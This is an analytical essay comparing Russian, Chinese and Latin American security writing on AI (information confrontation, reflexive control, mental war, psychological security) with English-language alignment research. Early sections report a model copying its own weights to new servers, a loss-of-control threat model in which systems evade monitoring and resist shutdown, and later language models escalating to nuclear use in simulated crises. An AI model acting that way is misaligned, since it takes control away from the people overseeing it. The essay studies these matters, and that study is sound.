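# AI risk in Russian, Chinese and Latin American security scholarship, compared with English-language alignment research

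## What is being compared, and in what words?

Governments, armies and research groups in many countries now describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger, but they do not all mean the same danger. Security scholars who write in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese mostly treat AI as an instrument that a state or company uses to influence how people think, control what they know, or make a country dependent on foreign technology. English-language alignment research, a branch of computer science that draws on some philosophy, studies whether an AI system will do what its makers intend. Comparing the two requires some terms from each.

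### Alignment, misuse and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend; misalignment is the failure to do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes a simple case. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot, although its trainers thought they were teaching it to collect the coin. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to misbehave.

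Misuse is harm that a person, group or state does with an AI system that works as the user intends. For example, a chatbot might follow a swindler's instructions to write convincing letters that appear to come from a bank. Bengio and colleagues call this "malicious use" and list scams, fraud and blackmail among the documented cases.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. An example would be a system that copied itself to computers its developers could not reach and kept running after they tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which a model did part of this. Given the opportunity, it copied to new servers the code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that the experimenters had presented as its own. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing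 it, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control even though the system does not resist them.

Misalignment, loss of control and misuse overlap. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a person could also cause it through misuse, by building or instructing a system to escape control.

The word "intend" raises a harder problem, because the glossary of Bengio and colleagues allows the intentions to belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. If a propaganda office uses a chatbot that persuades foreigners of exactly what the office wants them to believe, the chatbot is misaligned by society's intentions, but by the user's it is aligned and the harm is misuse. Much of the Russian, Chinese and Latin American writing is about such cases. Alignment in the narrow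 sense would do nothing to prevent them, and might even give the propaganda office a more dependable tool.

"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment", and people in the field disagree about how broad. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition would cover misinformation, the distortion of democratic processes and the private concentration of power. They also find that researchers often treat these topics as marginal to AI safety or outside it. Whether "AI safety" neglects the threats that worry a scholar in Moscow or Brasília therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines the field.

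### Referent objects and securitisation

Security studies is the part of international relations that deals with threats to states and other communities. In its classical form, it concentrated on armies and the balance of power. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde widened the subject in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and two ideas they use there help in reading work on AI.

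The referent object is the thing an author wants to protect, such as a state, a population or humanity. If forged videos flood a country before an election, an author whose referent object is the voter will worry that people can no longer judge the candidates, and may propose labels and independent fact-checkers. An author who wants to protect the government in office will see a threat to public order, and may want the power to remove the videos, and perhaps much honest criticism too.

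Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Someone with standing makes the claim, and an audience has to accept it. The size of the danger does not determine whether an issue is securitised. Zwitter and de Wilde pointed out that traffic killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, while terrorist attacks killed an average of 5,312 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments left traffic deaths to ordinary politics and traffic law but gave terrorism top priority as a security matter.

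An issue can be both securitised and dangerous, so it is a mistake to use securitisation theory to debunk warnings. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies the theory to AI policy and treats narratives of existential risk from AI as securitising moves. That description covers alignment researchers as well as ministries. Someone who warns that AI could end humanity is asking for exceptional measures to protect humanity (the "referent object"), just as a defence official who warns that foreign algorithms are corrupting the nation is asking for them to protect the nation. The evidence for either warning needs to be examined separately from whether the warning is a securitising move.

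### Five questions for any threat model

A threat model is an account of who or what causes harm, by what path, to whom, and what would prevent it. Computer scientists use the term more narrowly. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, a researcher who tests a model's resistance to attack specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The broader sense lets us ask the same questions about a machine learning paper and a military journal article. The table gives the answers for loss of control, roughly as Bengio and colleagues describe it, and for an invented influence campaign.

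| Question | Loss of control | Foreign influence campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts? | An AI system with goals its developers did not intend | A foreign government and the firms it hires |
| By what path? | The system evades monitoring, acts on its own over long periods and resists shutdown | The government uses AI to write and target misleading messages |
| What does it harm? | People's ability to correct or stop the system | Citizens' beliefs and their trust in one another |
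| Whom or what does the author want to protect? | Humanity, in the gravest versions | Voters, the nation or the government, depending on the author |
| What remedy follows? | Better training, monitoring, limits on the system's access and permissions | Detection, education, censorship or domestic platforms |

The third and fourth questions look alike but need separate answers. An influence campaign acts on the minds of citizens, but an author may care about those minds mainly because the state depends on their loyalty. Authors seldom say why they care, so the proposed remedy is often the best clue. Two authors may describe the harm in the same way, yet one may propose teaching people to check sources and the other restricting which sources they can see.

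### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from deliberate harm. *The Language of Nuclear Security* (Homan, Rane and colleagues, 2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary puts theft and sabotage under nuclear security and accidents under nuclear safety. Russian *bezopasnost*, Chinese *anquan*, Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* each normally cover both, and Spiekermann notes that the German and Swedish words do too. Readers have to work out which meaning is intended from context or an added adjective. A blog post, *Safety Versus Security*, describes a presentation on this distinction that nearly lost its point in Spanish before someone caught the problem at the dry run.

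The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", and a translator's choice between them can change how a text on AI risk reads. The preface to a 2019 Chinese white paper on AI standards repeats an instruction from Xi Jinping, translated as "to ensure the security, reliability, and control of artificial intelligence". In this wording, it could be an order to guard a national asset. With "safety" in place of "security", an alignment researcher could take it for a summary of the field's own aims. The English version, *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its translator explains in a note that debatable cases default to "security", so a count of that word in the English text partly reflects this rule.

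The same thing happens in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of another white paper, from a Chinese think tank. It uses "security issues" in a passage on public worry about AI, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to the statements of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. Most English speakers would call these safety issues. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, Chinese speakers use *anquan* both for human control over AI and for the policing of content and networks. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that this ambiguity often obscures which type of extreme risk is under discussion.

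English-speaking institutions can signal a change of focus by replacing "safety" with "security". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus. In Spanish the distinction mostly disappears, because the natural translation of both names is *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*.

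English usage is also less consistent than the nuclear glossary suggests. Bengio and colleagues include protection against malicious misuse in their definition of an AI system's safety, and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack on the system or a leak of its code. Under the nuclear rule, misuse would be a security matter, as it is for Kyle.

Even a language with separate words for safety and security can be unclear. Turkish has *güvenlik* and *emniyet*, but Homan and colleagues found that Turkey's atomic energy authority used *güvenlik* for safety and *emniyet* for security, while the foreign and defence ministries did the reverse. The ministries worried more about deliberate threats, so they used the more common word, *güvenlik*, for security.

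The importance of vocabulary is easy to exaggerate, because speakers of Chinese or Portuguese can say whether they mean an accident or an attack. *Security in Slavic* (Makarova, Nesset and Janda 2025) compares the words for security and safety across the Slavic languages and finds many similarities and some differences, including whether a word is transparent or opaque. (*Bezopasnost* looks transparent, since *bez* means "without" and *opasnost* means "danger".) But a shared word lets an author move from accidents to enemies without announcing the change. Whether authors do this has to be checked in their texts, and one piece of evidence is that, by Guo and Zhang's count, *anquan* often appears near the word for stability in Chinese policy documents.

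Some disagreements would remain even if every term were translated perfectly. In *Divided by a common language*, Giles and Hagestad (2013) examined Chinese, Russian and English definitions in the neighbouring field of cyber security. They found that Russian and Chinese doctrine emphasises very different challenges from those that concern Britain and the United States, and that direct translation adds to the confusion. Khasanova, in *Conceptual Discrepancies in Russian and Western Approaches to the International Regulation*, studies a lasting example. Through more than two decades of negotiations, Russia has referred to "information space" where Western countries have used "cyberspace". The Russian term more readily includes what people read and believe, a difference that is political as well as verbal.

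### Who writes these texts

Russian work on the subject comes from officers who write in military journals, such as the defence ministry's *Voennaya mysl* (Military Thought), and from scholars at universities and institutes, some of them attached to ministries. Chinese authors include staff of the armed forces' academies and of state think tanks. For example, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which published the white paper with Xi's instruction, answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In Latin America, work comes from civilian universities and from war colleges, where officers and civilian officials study strategy.

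An author's employer affects what one can infer from an argument, though it does not make the argument wrong. An officer's article is not doctrine, and may be meant to test reactions to an idea or to win funding. Agreement among several authors from one ministry's institutes is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent scholars. English-language alignment research calls for similar caution, since some of it comes from companies that sell the systems under study.

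Censorship distorts the record mainly by limiting what authors say about their own state. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to fifteen years in prison for spreading what the authorities deem false information about the armed forces. In China, the Communist Party's propaganda department supervises publishing. An author in either country can write at length about American manipulation of public opinion but takes a real risk by writing about manipulation at home, so silence about the latter is little evidence of what the author thinks. Most Latin American scholars are freer to criticise their governments, though serving officers still answer to superiors.

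Readers of English also depend on what others choose to translate. DigiChina translated only excerpts of its white paper. Giles used Russian-language sources and interviews to study how Russia views conflict in cyberspace, but the study appeared in a US defence series, with a foreword about countries that the United States might face as adversaries. Institutions with such concerns have good reason to pick texts about conflict, so Russian and Chinese thought probably looks more warlike in English than in the original languages. Much other work never becomes public in any language. Homan and colleagues found little open information on nuclear security in the three countries they studied, and less in local languages than in English. Military work on AI is unlikely to be more open than work on nuclear security.

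"Non-Anglophone" is an English speaker's label for authors who don't share a single tradition, and an inexact one, since a number of them also publish in English. A Chinese officer who expects AI to decide the next war and a Brazilian scholar who fears dependence on foreign cloud companies may disagree about what needs protecting and how to protect it, and each may have more in common with some American colleague than with the other.

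The comparison also varies discipline along with language, because it sets security scholars writing in four other languages beside technical researchers writing in English. English has a large security literature too, on propaganda and cyberwar among other things, and China has alignment researchers who publish in English, as most of the field does. Part of the difference between a strategist in Moscow and an alignment researcher in San Francisco therefore comes from their disciplines rather than their languages or backgrounds.

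## What is information confrontation, and what does AI add to it?

Russian strategists had a theory of how states fight through information long before they wrote much about AI. They call this struggle *informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*, or information confrontation, and they mostly discuss AI's power over people's minds in terms of that theory.

### Data and minds

Information confrontation is a lasting struggle in which states use information to gain an advantage over each other. *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World*, by the Russian scholars Bazavluk and Kovalev (2025), divides it into a technical part, which covers computers, networks and the equipment that depends on them, and a psychological part, which covers what people believe and value. A state can attack or defend in both. The two overlap in practice because a message has to pass through some technical system before it can change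 anyone's mind.

*Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* relates this pairing to a Russian understanding of information as both technical data and cognitive content. Suppose hackers cut the power to a city and then spread a rumour that the government did it to punish the residents. A British or American official would probably assign the power cut to cyber specialists and the rumour to disinformation specialists, while a Russian theorist would see both as parts of a single operation.

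In June 2009, Russia, China and four Central Asian states met in Yekaterinburg and signed the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, which defines information war as a confrontation between two or more states. Its aims include damaging information systems, undermining political and economic systems, "psychologically manipulating masses of the population to destabilize society and the State", and forcing a state to take decisions that suit its opponent. The definition requires neither armed force nor a declaration of war. An information weapon is any technology, tool or method that a state uses in an information war, so the term could cover a television series as well as a computer virus.

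The agreement's "information space" includes activities that affect individual and social consciousness. According to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (2025), Russian military thinkers extend state sovereignty into this space, which the state must protect from outside threats and control from within. On this view, a foreign broadcast can look like a border violation.

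The struggle also continues in peacetime. Puranen and Kukkola describe how, in the years before 2022, Russian theorists came to see armed struggle as less central to war and argued that information superiority would decide future conflicts. The invasion of Ukraine has turned their attention back, at least for now, to winning large conventional wars. The idea of a permanent struggle also gives a government a reason to keep the exceptional powers it took to meet an attack, since the attack is never considered over.

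Bazavluk and Kovalev are certain that the United States is the main aggressor. They cite the military analyst A. A. Bartosh, who believes that it plans to break up Russia, then bring China under control, and then extend its influence over India and other Eurasian states. They support this with American strategy documents that call Russia and China threats and competitors. This is weak evidence, because a government can call another country a threat without planning to break it up. Bazavluk and Kovalev also want Russia to do more than defend itself. They cite with approval colleagues who think it should go on the offensive, and one who advocates copying the manipulative strategies he attributes to Russia's adversaries.

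### How reflexive control works

Reflexive control means giving an opponent information that leads it to freely make the choice one wants. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist who later moved to the West, described it as passing an enemy the grounds for its decision. Unlike ordinary lying, it aims to produce a particular action rather than a false belief, and the information used may be partly true.

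Much of what English speakers know about the theory comes from Timothy Thomas, an American analyst. One of the examples in Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, is the Soviet practice of parading fake intercontinental missiles, and it shows the steps well:

1. Study how the opponent learns about the world. Foreign military attachés went to Soviet parades because these were among the few legal chances to see Soviet weapons, and they reported home in detail.
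2. Find a weak point in what Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian theorist, called the opponent's "filter", the stock of concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to tell true data from false. The weak point here was presumably the trust that analysts placed in what an attaché had seen.
3. Supply the grounds for a decision. The fake missiles had huge warheads, which suggested that each could carry several.
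4. Supply confirmation. The Soviet authorities planted further evidence for Western intelligence services to find when they checked.
5. Let the opponent decide. Western scientists who tried to copy the technology would waste time and money on a dead end, and would think the idea their own.

Thomas explains what the planners hoped for but names no Western project that the fakes sent astray.

Leonenko also gave the theory a scale, the degree of reflex. Side A has a degree of zero if it acts without regard to side B. Its degree is one if it predicts B's behaviour but assumes that B is not thinking about A. If B has a degree of one and A takes this into account, A has a degree of two, and so on. An American analyst who assumed that the Soviet army paraded whatever it owned, no matter who was watching, had a degree of one. The officers who built fakes to deceive that analyst had a degree of two.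 An analyst who suspected them of doing so would have had a degree of three. In the theory, the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning.

Visual deception is only one of the available methods. Major General M. D. Ionov, who wrote about the subject from the 1970s, listed four: pressuring the opponent with threats or shows of force, presenting false information, interfering with its decision-making procedure, and changing the time it has to decide. A published doctrine that misstates how an army fights would be an example of interfering with the procedure, while a surprise attack reduces the time to decide.

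It is hard to establish whether reflexive control works as its theorists describe. Thomas retells a story he heard from a lieutenant in Russia's interior ministry. In October 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin had been occupying the parliament building in Moscow for days. The security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building and killing Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi told the crowd from the balcony to capture the television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to move against them. The broadcast may have caused this, but a large and angry crowd had just overcome the police, and the two men might have sent it to the television station anyway.

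The same difficulty applies to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Some Russians regard it as American reflexive control against the Soviet Union, because it drew the country into spending that it could not afford. But an American government that simply wanted a missile shield would have done the same thing.

The concept has also become very broad. Thomas (2019), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, a study for the US European Command, finds some twenty uses of it, including deterrence, arms negotiations, military doctrine and a computer virus. The virus case can be called reflexive control, but the term adds little to calling it a trick. In 2012, supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny received e-mails that promised instructions for a rally, and they opened an attachment that wrecked their computers.

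Still, the idea has official standing. In 2011 Russia's defence ministry adopted a definition of information war nearly the same as the one in the 2009 agreement. The definition's last clause is about forcing a state to make decisions in its opponents' interests, and Thomas reads it as a half-hidden reference to reflexive control.

### Speed, personal targeting and feedback

Classical reflexive control takes a lot of work because the controller has to know how a particular opponent thinks, sometimes down to psychological profiles of individual officers. In 2015, the Russian military authors V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin proposed that the army set up a special force to study opponents and prepare "information packets" for them. Generative AI could do some of this work.

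The most obvious gain from AI is speed. A language model can write a forged order, or a hundred versions of a rumour, in less time than a staff officer needs to write one. That helps with Ionov's method of cutting the time an opponent has to decide. F. Chausov, writing in the Russian navy's journal, treats reflexive control as a way to disorganise the cycle in which an enemy finds a target, assesses it, decides and strikes. As that cycle gets shorter, a forgery that takes a week to prepare becomes less useful.

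Personal targeting would turn a method for use against a few commanders into one for use against many people. Fedorchenko (2025), in *«Smart polemos»*, a Russian article on AI in information wars, describes a project in which an AI system interviewed 1,052 people and researchers then built a simulation of each. Fedorchenko reports that the simulations reproduced the real people's answers with 85% accuracy. In reflexive control terms, each simulation is a copy of a person's filter, on which a controller could rehearse. But predicting a person's survey answers is much easier than predicting what a general will do in a crisis. It is also uncertain whether tailoring a message helps. Of three persuasion experiments that Fedorchenko cites, two found an advantage and one attributed the persuasion to general messages.

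Feedback may be the most important thing AI adds, because the older method had so little of it. The officers who paraded fake missiles had to guess from their spies' reports whether anyone had believed in them. A chatbot gets the user's reply within seconds. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with a writing assistant that suggested how to continue a text whenever the user paused for three quarters of a second. The system recorded how long people considered each suggestion and how many they accepted. An operator who wanted to steer users could drop the suggestions that failed and gradually refine the ones that worked.

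This advantage belongs mainly to whoever runs the service. A foreign army can post messages on a social network and count the reactions, but normally only the company that owns the network can see how long each reader hesitated. This feedback is one reason a state that believes in information confrontation would worry about whose platforms and AI models its citizens use.

Computers also help the defender, as Leonenko pointed out in 1995. They process data quickly and accurately, so they can expose a deception that would have fooled a tired officer. But they lack intuition and may accept something that the officer would have found odd. Thomas recalls that Yugoslav forces deceived NATO's sensors during the Kosovo war, and NATO fired at fake targets. When an army relies on AI to sort its intelligence, the AI becomes part of the army's filter, and an opponent can study the AI and feed it misleading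 information too.

Leonenko was alarmed that people leave some decisions to machines that cannot assess the situation. This is closer to alignment researchers' concerns than most Russian writing on information war. A guidance system that attacks a decoy does something nobody on its own side wanted, even though it has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

### Mental war

The most ambitious Russian account of attacks on the mind comes from Andrei Ilnitsky, a senior researcher at the defence ministry's Military University. He set out his concept of mental war in the journal *Voennaya mysl* in 2021. His *Обеспечение субъектности в «серой зоне»* ("Ensuring Agency in the Grey Zone", 2026) places mental war at the top of a three-level scheme.

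| Level | Ilnitsky's name for it | What it acts on | How fast it destroys trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Information war | Facts, through fakes and planted stories | Immediately |
| Operational | Cognitive operations | Perception, thinking and mood | Fairly quickly |
| Strategic | Mental war | Worldview, history and the identity of a civilisation | Slowly but irreversibly |

Mental war aims to "occupy" an opponent's consciousness, paralyse its will and destroy its moral foundations. The attacker acts in secret, and the effects often appear only generations later. Ilnitsky thinks mental war partly succeeded against Russia in the 1990s, when the country's elite adopted terms such as "democratisation", "market" and "human rights" in their Western meanings. He wants Russia to adopt a Strategy of Mental Security and to recover its own political language through education, the media and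 a renewal of the elite.

AI plays a small part in the theory, which would hold together without Ilnitsky's two remarks about AI. He mentions that an attacker can use it to analyse people's psychological and emotional profiles and to generate content for each of them. Elsewhere he describes AI algorithms and deepfakes (synthetic recordings of real people) as a problem for Western states, whose leaders lose authority because they have to compete with anonymous fabrications.

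The theory's main weakness is that no observation seems to count against it. Bazavluk and Kovalev infer from Ilnitsky's work that a "mental intrusion" has taken place if the characteristic traits of one nation become evident in another. By that standard, the Bolsheviks' adoption of Karl Marx's ideas would count as a German attack. People borrow ideas, fashions and institutions from abroad for many reasons, and this test does not distinguish such borrowing from aggression. The long delay before effects appear also makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can check today whether an operation will change Russians' identity in 2060. Ilnitsky also compares the condition of "neither peace nor war" to a quantum superposition, but the comparison yields no prediction.

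Some Russian scholars are more cautious. Medushevskiy (2023), of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, writes in *Cognitive Warfare* that cognitive war in the full sense is probably still to come. He finds no agreed definition that would separate it from information war, cyberwar or psychological war. In one of his examples, one side in a conflict suddenly withdraws its assets from the other's banks. This could be a rational economic decision or an attempt to set off a political crisis, and an outsider could not tell which from the withdrawal alone.

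Russian and Western writers also each describe the other side as the inventor of methods used in the "grey zone" between war and peace, and say their own side is only resisting them. Ilnitsky presents Russia as the target of Western hybrid aggression in the grey zone since 2007. Medushevskiy reports that Western specialists credit Russian strategists with developing grey-zone war and cite Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014 as its successes.

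### Who orders the deepfakes?

Fedorchenko, a political scientist at Moscow State University, draws more on actual events. His term "smart polemos", after the Greek personification of war, means the use of AI in armed conflicts and information wars. He reviews the literature and then examines a series of cases as political intrigues. In the model he uses, an intrigue has at least two moves. Someone first makes and spreads a deepfake, then uses the scandal for a further purpose.

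In 2018, for example, a Belgian social-democratic party commissioned a fake video of Donald Trump mocking Belgium over its climate policy, to draw attention to a petition. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals admitted to ordering the calls and was fined $6 million. In India, fake videos showed Bollywood actors attacking the government and endorsing the opposition.

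Fedorchenko concludes that every case has a sponsor with a hidden aim, a victim and a scenario of several moves. He chose a model that involves looking for these elements, so the conclusion is less informative than it sounds. The sponsors' identities stand out more. In Belgium, the United States and India, they appear to have been domestic politicians, consultants or supporters who wanted to influence their compatriots. None of the article's cases is a Russian operation. The clearest cross-border cases are propaganda by Islamic State and a plan by American special forces, reported by the news site *The Intercept* in 2024, to acquire tools for creating fake internet users.

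The article does mention researchers who consider it unproven that AI will make disinformation more persuasive, and a Dutch experiment in which people found a deepfake no more convincing than a written text. It also reports a study in which five language models played out international crises and all of them escalated, in some runs as far as nuclear weapons. An alignment researcher would want to know why the models escalated, whereas Fedorchenko cites the study as evidence that "smart polemos" endangers societies and states. Fedorchenko later insists that responsibility for such systems must rest with a person, a company or a state.

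His remedy is a "digital ecumene", in which the technology companies, news agencies and broadcasters of Russia and Belarus would share standards, coordinate their output and defend their countries' values at home and abroad. Because it is a response to foreign powers, it would not have helped the Belgians, who were deceived by one of their own political parties.

### What officers expect of AI

Mental war and deepfakes can leave the impression that Russian military writers think about AI mainly as a means of manipulation. The study by Puranen and Kukkola corrects this. They collected Russian articles through EastView, a commercial database of military and security periodicals, covering 1 January 2014 to 14 October 2024, and added leading foreign-policy journals. Official documents, speeches and news reports served as background. They then coded the references to AI, grouped them by theme,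 and condensed the themes into seven "core assumptions":

1. AI will improve command and control. Older automated systems follow fixed rules, whereas AI can learn and can help commanders decide on incomplete information.
2. Robots will fill the battlefields of the future on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and the most advanced will act on their own.
3. AI is asymmetric, so a fairly small investment in it could neutralise a stronger opponent's forces.
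4. Success in both peace and war depends on information superiority, which AI helps to achieve. In war it comes first, and makes air superiority and then a ground advance possible.
5. AI will change the quality of military power. Some authors expect it to make weapons five to fifteen times as effective.
6. AI affects strategic stability, because it might make it possible to destroy an enemy's leadership or nuclear forces in a first strike.
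7. A great power's sovereignty depends on having its own information technology, including AI.

Influence on people's minds appears in this list mainly under information superiority and sovereignty, and to some extent under asymmetry, because specialists in psychological warfare expect AI to amplify the effects of information. The rest is mostly about weapons, commanders and nuclear deterrence, and would be familiar to readers of American military journals.

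Puranen and Kukkola do not report how many articles they coded or how many authors held each assumption, so a view held by three officers could look as common as one held by fifty. They acknowledge that Russian authors seldom state the link between AI and asymmetric response outright, so that assumption is partly the researchers' own reconstruction. They also warn that debates in the journals do not match what the armed forces do. While theorists wrote about winning wars through information, the military kept preparing for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence.

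Russian authors treat AI as a new capability within existing theories of information war and have not yet built a new theory around it, whereas Chinese authors expect a much deeper transformation. Russian authors also tend to see AI as more of a threat than an opportunity.

A few Russian military authors discuss what could go wrong with AI itself, though none of the seven core assumptions concerns an AI system that stops obeying its own commanders. D. V. Galkin and A. V. Stepanov published an article in *Voennaya mysl* in 2021 on the *bezopasnost* of using AI in military systems. Puranen and Kukkola translate the word as "security", but "safety" would fit equally well. In 2023 R. A. Durnev and two colleagues argued in the journal of Russia's academy of missile and artillery sciences that the risks of AI technologies need assessment. Puranen and Kukkola cite both articles when they discuss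 military scholars who raise ethical and normative objections to AI in combat, expect autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years, and dismiss the idea of "terminator" androids.

### Does "information security" license censorship?

Critics of the Russian concept object that a government can use it to silence anyone it dislikes. The text of the 2009 agreement supports their objection, since it lists information harmful to the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" of other states among the main threats. Under an annex, this includes distorting the picture of a state's political system or its domestic and foreign policy, and the source of the threat may be a state, an organisation or a single person. A foreign journalist who reports on corruption in a ministry could fit that description if the ministry calls the report distorted.

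The agreement's defenders can cite the same text in reply. Its preamble presents information security as important for human rights, and Article 4 commits the parties to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. The harmful information it describes is aimed at other states, so on its face the agreement covers foreign propaganda and not criticism from a country's own citizens. Defenders can reasonably argue that voters deceived by a foreign intelligence service are not choosing freely, so a state that protects them from deception is protecting their freedom.

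Defenders also accuse Western governments of hypocrisy, and here they have a point. Medushevskiy observes that warnings about a "fifth column" in a NATO-sponsored report on cognitive warfare resemble those in conservative Russian media, with the sides reversed. The European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, saying they spread propaganda for the invasion of Ukraine.

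Even if Brussels is hypocritical, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization agreement does little to stop a government that wants to censor, though it does not order any government to do so. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, also allows governments to restrict speech for national security, but it gives everyone the right to seek and share information and permits only necessary restrictions. In the English text of the Shanghai agreement, that right belongs to "each Party", which means a state, and the law may restrict it to protect national security and public safety without showing that the restriction is necessary. The parties settle disputes by consulting one another, so the agreement gives a censored citizen nowhere to appeal.

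AI makes the question more pressing because it changes defence as well as attack. Some military authors in Puranen and Kukkola's study expect AI systems to protect and control the national information space through "control centres", and the same systems could influence the people who use that space. To find foreign manipulation, such a centre would have to monitor what everyone writes, so it could identify domestic critics as easily as foreign agents.

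## What do Russian scholars mean by malicious use of AI against psychological security?

Evgeny Pashentsev and Darya Bazarkina start from harm to people's minds, which a lone swindler or a government can cause, whereas theorists of information confrontation start from a contest between states. This focus brings their work closer than most Russian scholarship to English-language writing on AI misuse. Pashentsev, a leading researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, coordinates an international research group on the malicious use of AI against psychological security. The group was founded in 2019, and its 2023 handbook had 23 contributors from 11 countries. Bazarkina works at the Institute of Europe of the Russian Academy of Sciences and has written mostly about terrorism and communication.

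### A definition and five scales

In *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*, Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019) define international psychological security as protecting international relations from negative informational and psychological influences. They extend an older Russian idea, national psychological security, or protecting a country's citizens, social groups and population as a whole from such influences. Their version covers deliberate attempts by any state or other organisation to destabilise the international situation for competitive advantage. In *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Pashentsev (2021) defines malicious use as an "intentional antisocial action", whether explicit or implicit.

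These definitions depend on the words "negative" and "antisocial", which are never precisely defined. "Negative" can't simply mean upsetting, because an accurate warning about an epidemic frightens people and a false reassurance calms them. Pashentsev's examples of antisocial circles range from individual criminals and neo-fascists to commercial firms and the media, so analysts can decide for themselves whose influence counts as antisocial.

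Bazarkina and Pashentsev also classify malicious uses on five scales. The last column of the table applies these scales to an incident in May 2023, when verified Twitter accounts shared a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon and American share prices briefly fell. The incident appears in the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024).

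| Scale | Categories | The fake photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Already practised; possible but not yet used; possible in future; unidentified | Already practised |
| Territorial reach | Local, regional, global | Probably global |
| Degree of damage | Insignificant, significant, major, catastrophic | Insignificant or significant |
| Speed of spread | Slow, fast, rapid | Rapid |
| Form of spread | Open, hidden | Open, though its origin was hidden |

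These entries are doubtful because the scheme has no thresholds. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the photograph and still rate the damage differently.

Feasibility is the most useful scale because it separates attacks that have happened from attacks that have only been imagined, but Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't apply it to their own list of threats. The list includes DeepLocker, malware that IBM researchers had already built to show how an attack could stay concealed until it reached a particular victim. It also includes "synthetic information products", a speculation by two other Russian authors, Larina and Ovchinsky. These products would drive large numbers of people into depression and then prompt them to perform specific actions.

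Terrorists are the main attackers in the article. In one scenario, they use sentiment analysis (software that detects opinions and emotions in text) to pick victims from social media. A chatbot poses as someone who shares a victim's politics and invites the victim to a fake political event, where the terrorists kidnap or kill them. After a series of murders in several countries, the terrorists claim responsibility in the name of allied governments, hoping leaders will react before they have time to think.

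To prevent this, Bazarkina and Pashentsev suggest that security services use AI to check the time, venue, attendance and organisers of public events, and that genuine events carry a virtual certificate. The certificate would help people who had received a suspicious invitation, but it would also let the security services know who was organising every political meeting. Bazarkina and Pashentsev write that monitoring people's movements should not infringe their democratic rights, but they do not say who should enforce this.

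### Three levels of threat

The group's later reports use a simpler three-level scheme. The 2024 report, which Pashentsev coordinated, applies it to ten members of BRICS, an association that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

1. At the first level, antisocial groups spread a distorted picture of AI for their own benefit. They might tell people that robots will soon take everyone's job, or inflate expectations until technology shares collapse.
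2. At the second level, attackers use AI maliciously, but their main aim is not psychological. Terrorists who seized a city's AI-run transport system would mainly cause crashes, and panic would follow.
3. At the third level, psychological damage is the main aim. In June 2023, some radio and television stations in Russian regions broadcast a fake address in which Vladimir Putin announced mobilisation and martial law in three regions.

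The levels depend on the attacker's purpose, so the same tool can belong to more than one. In January 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues. Pashentsev treats deepfakes in this kind of fraud as a borderline case, since the criminals manipulate one person's mind to steal money. A terrorist drone attack is a second-level threat, but it becomes a third-level threat if the terrorists run an extensive information campaign alongside it.

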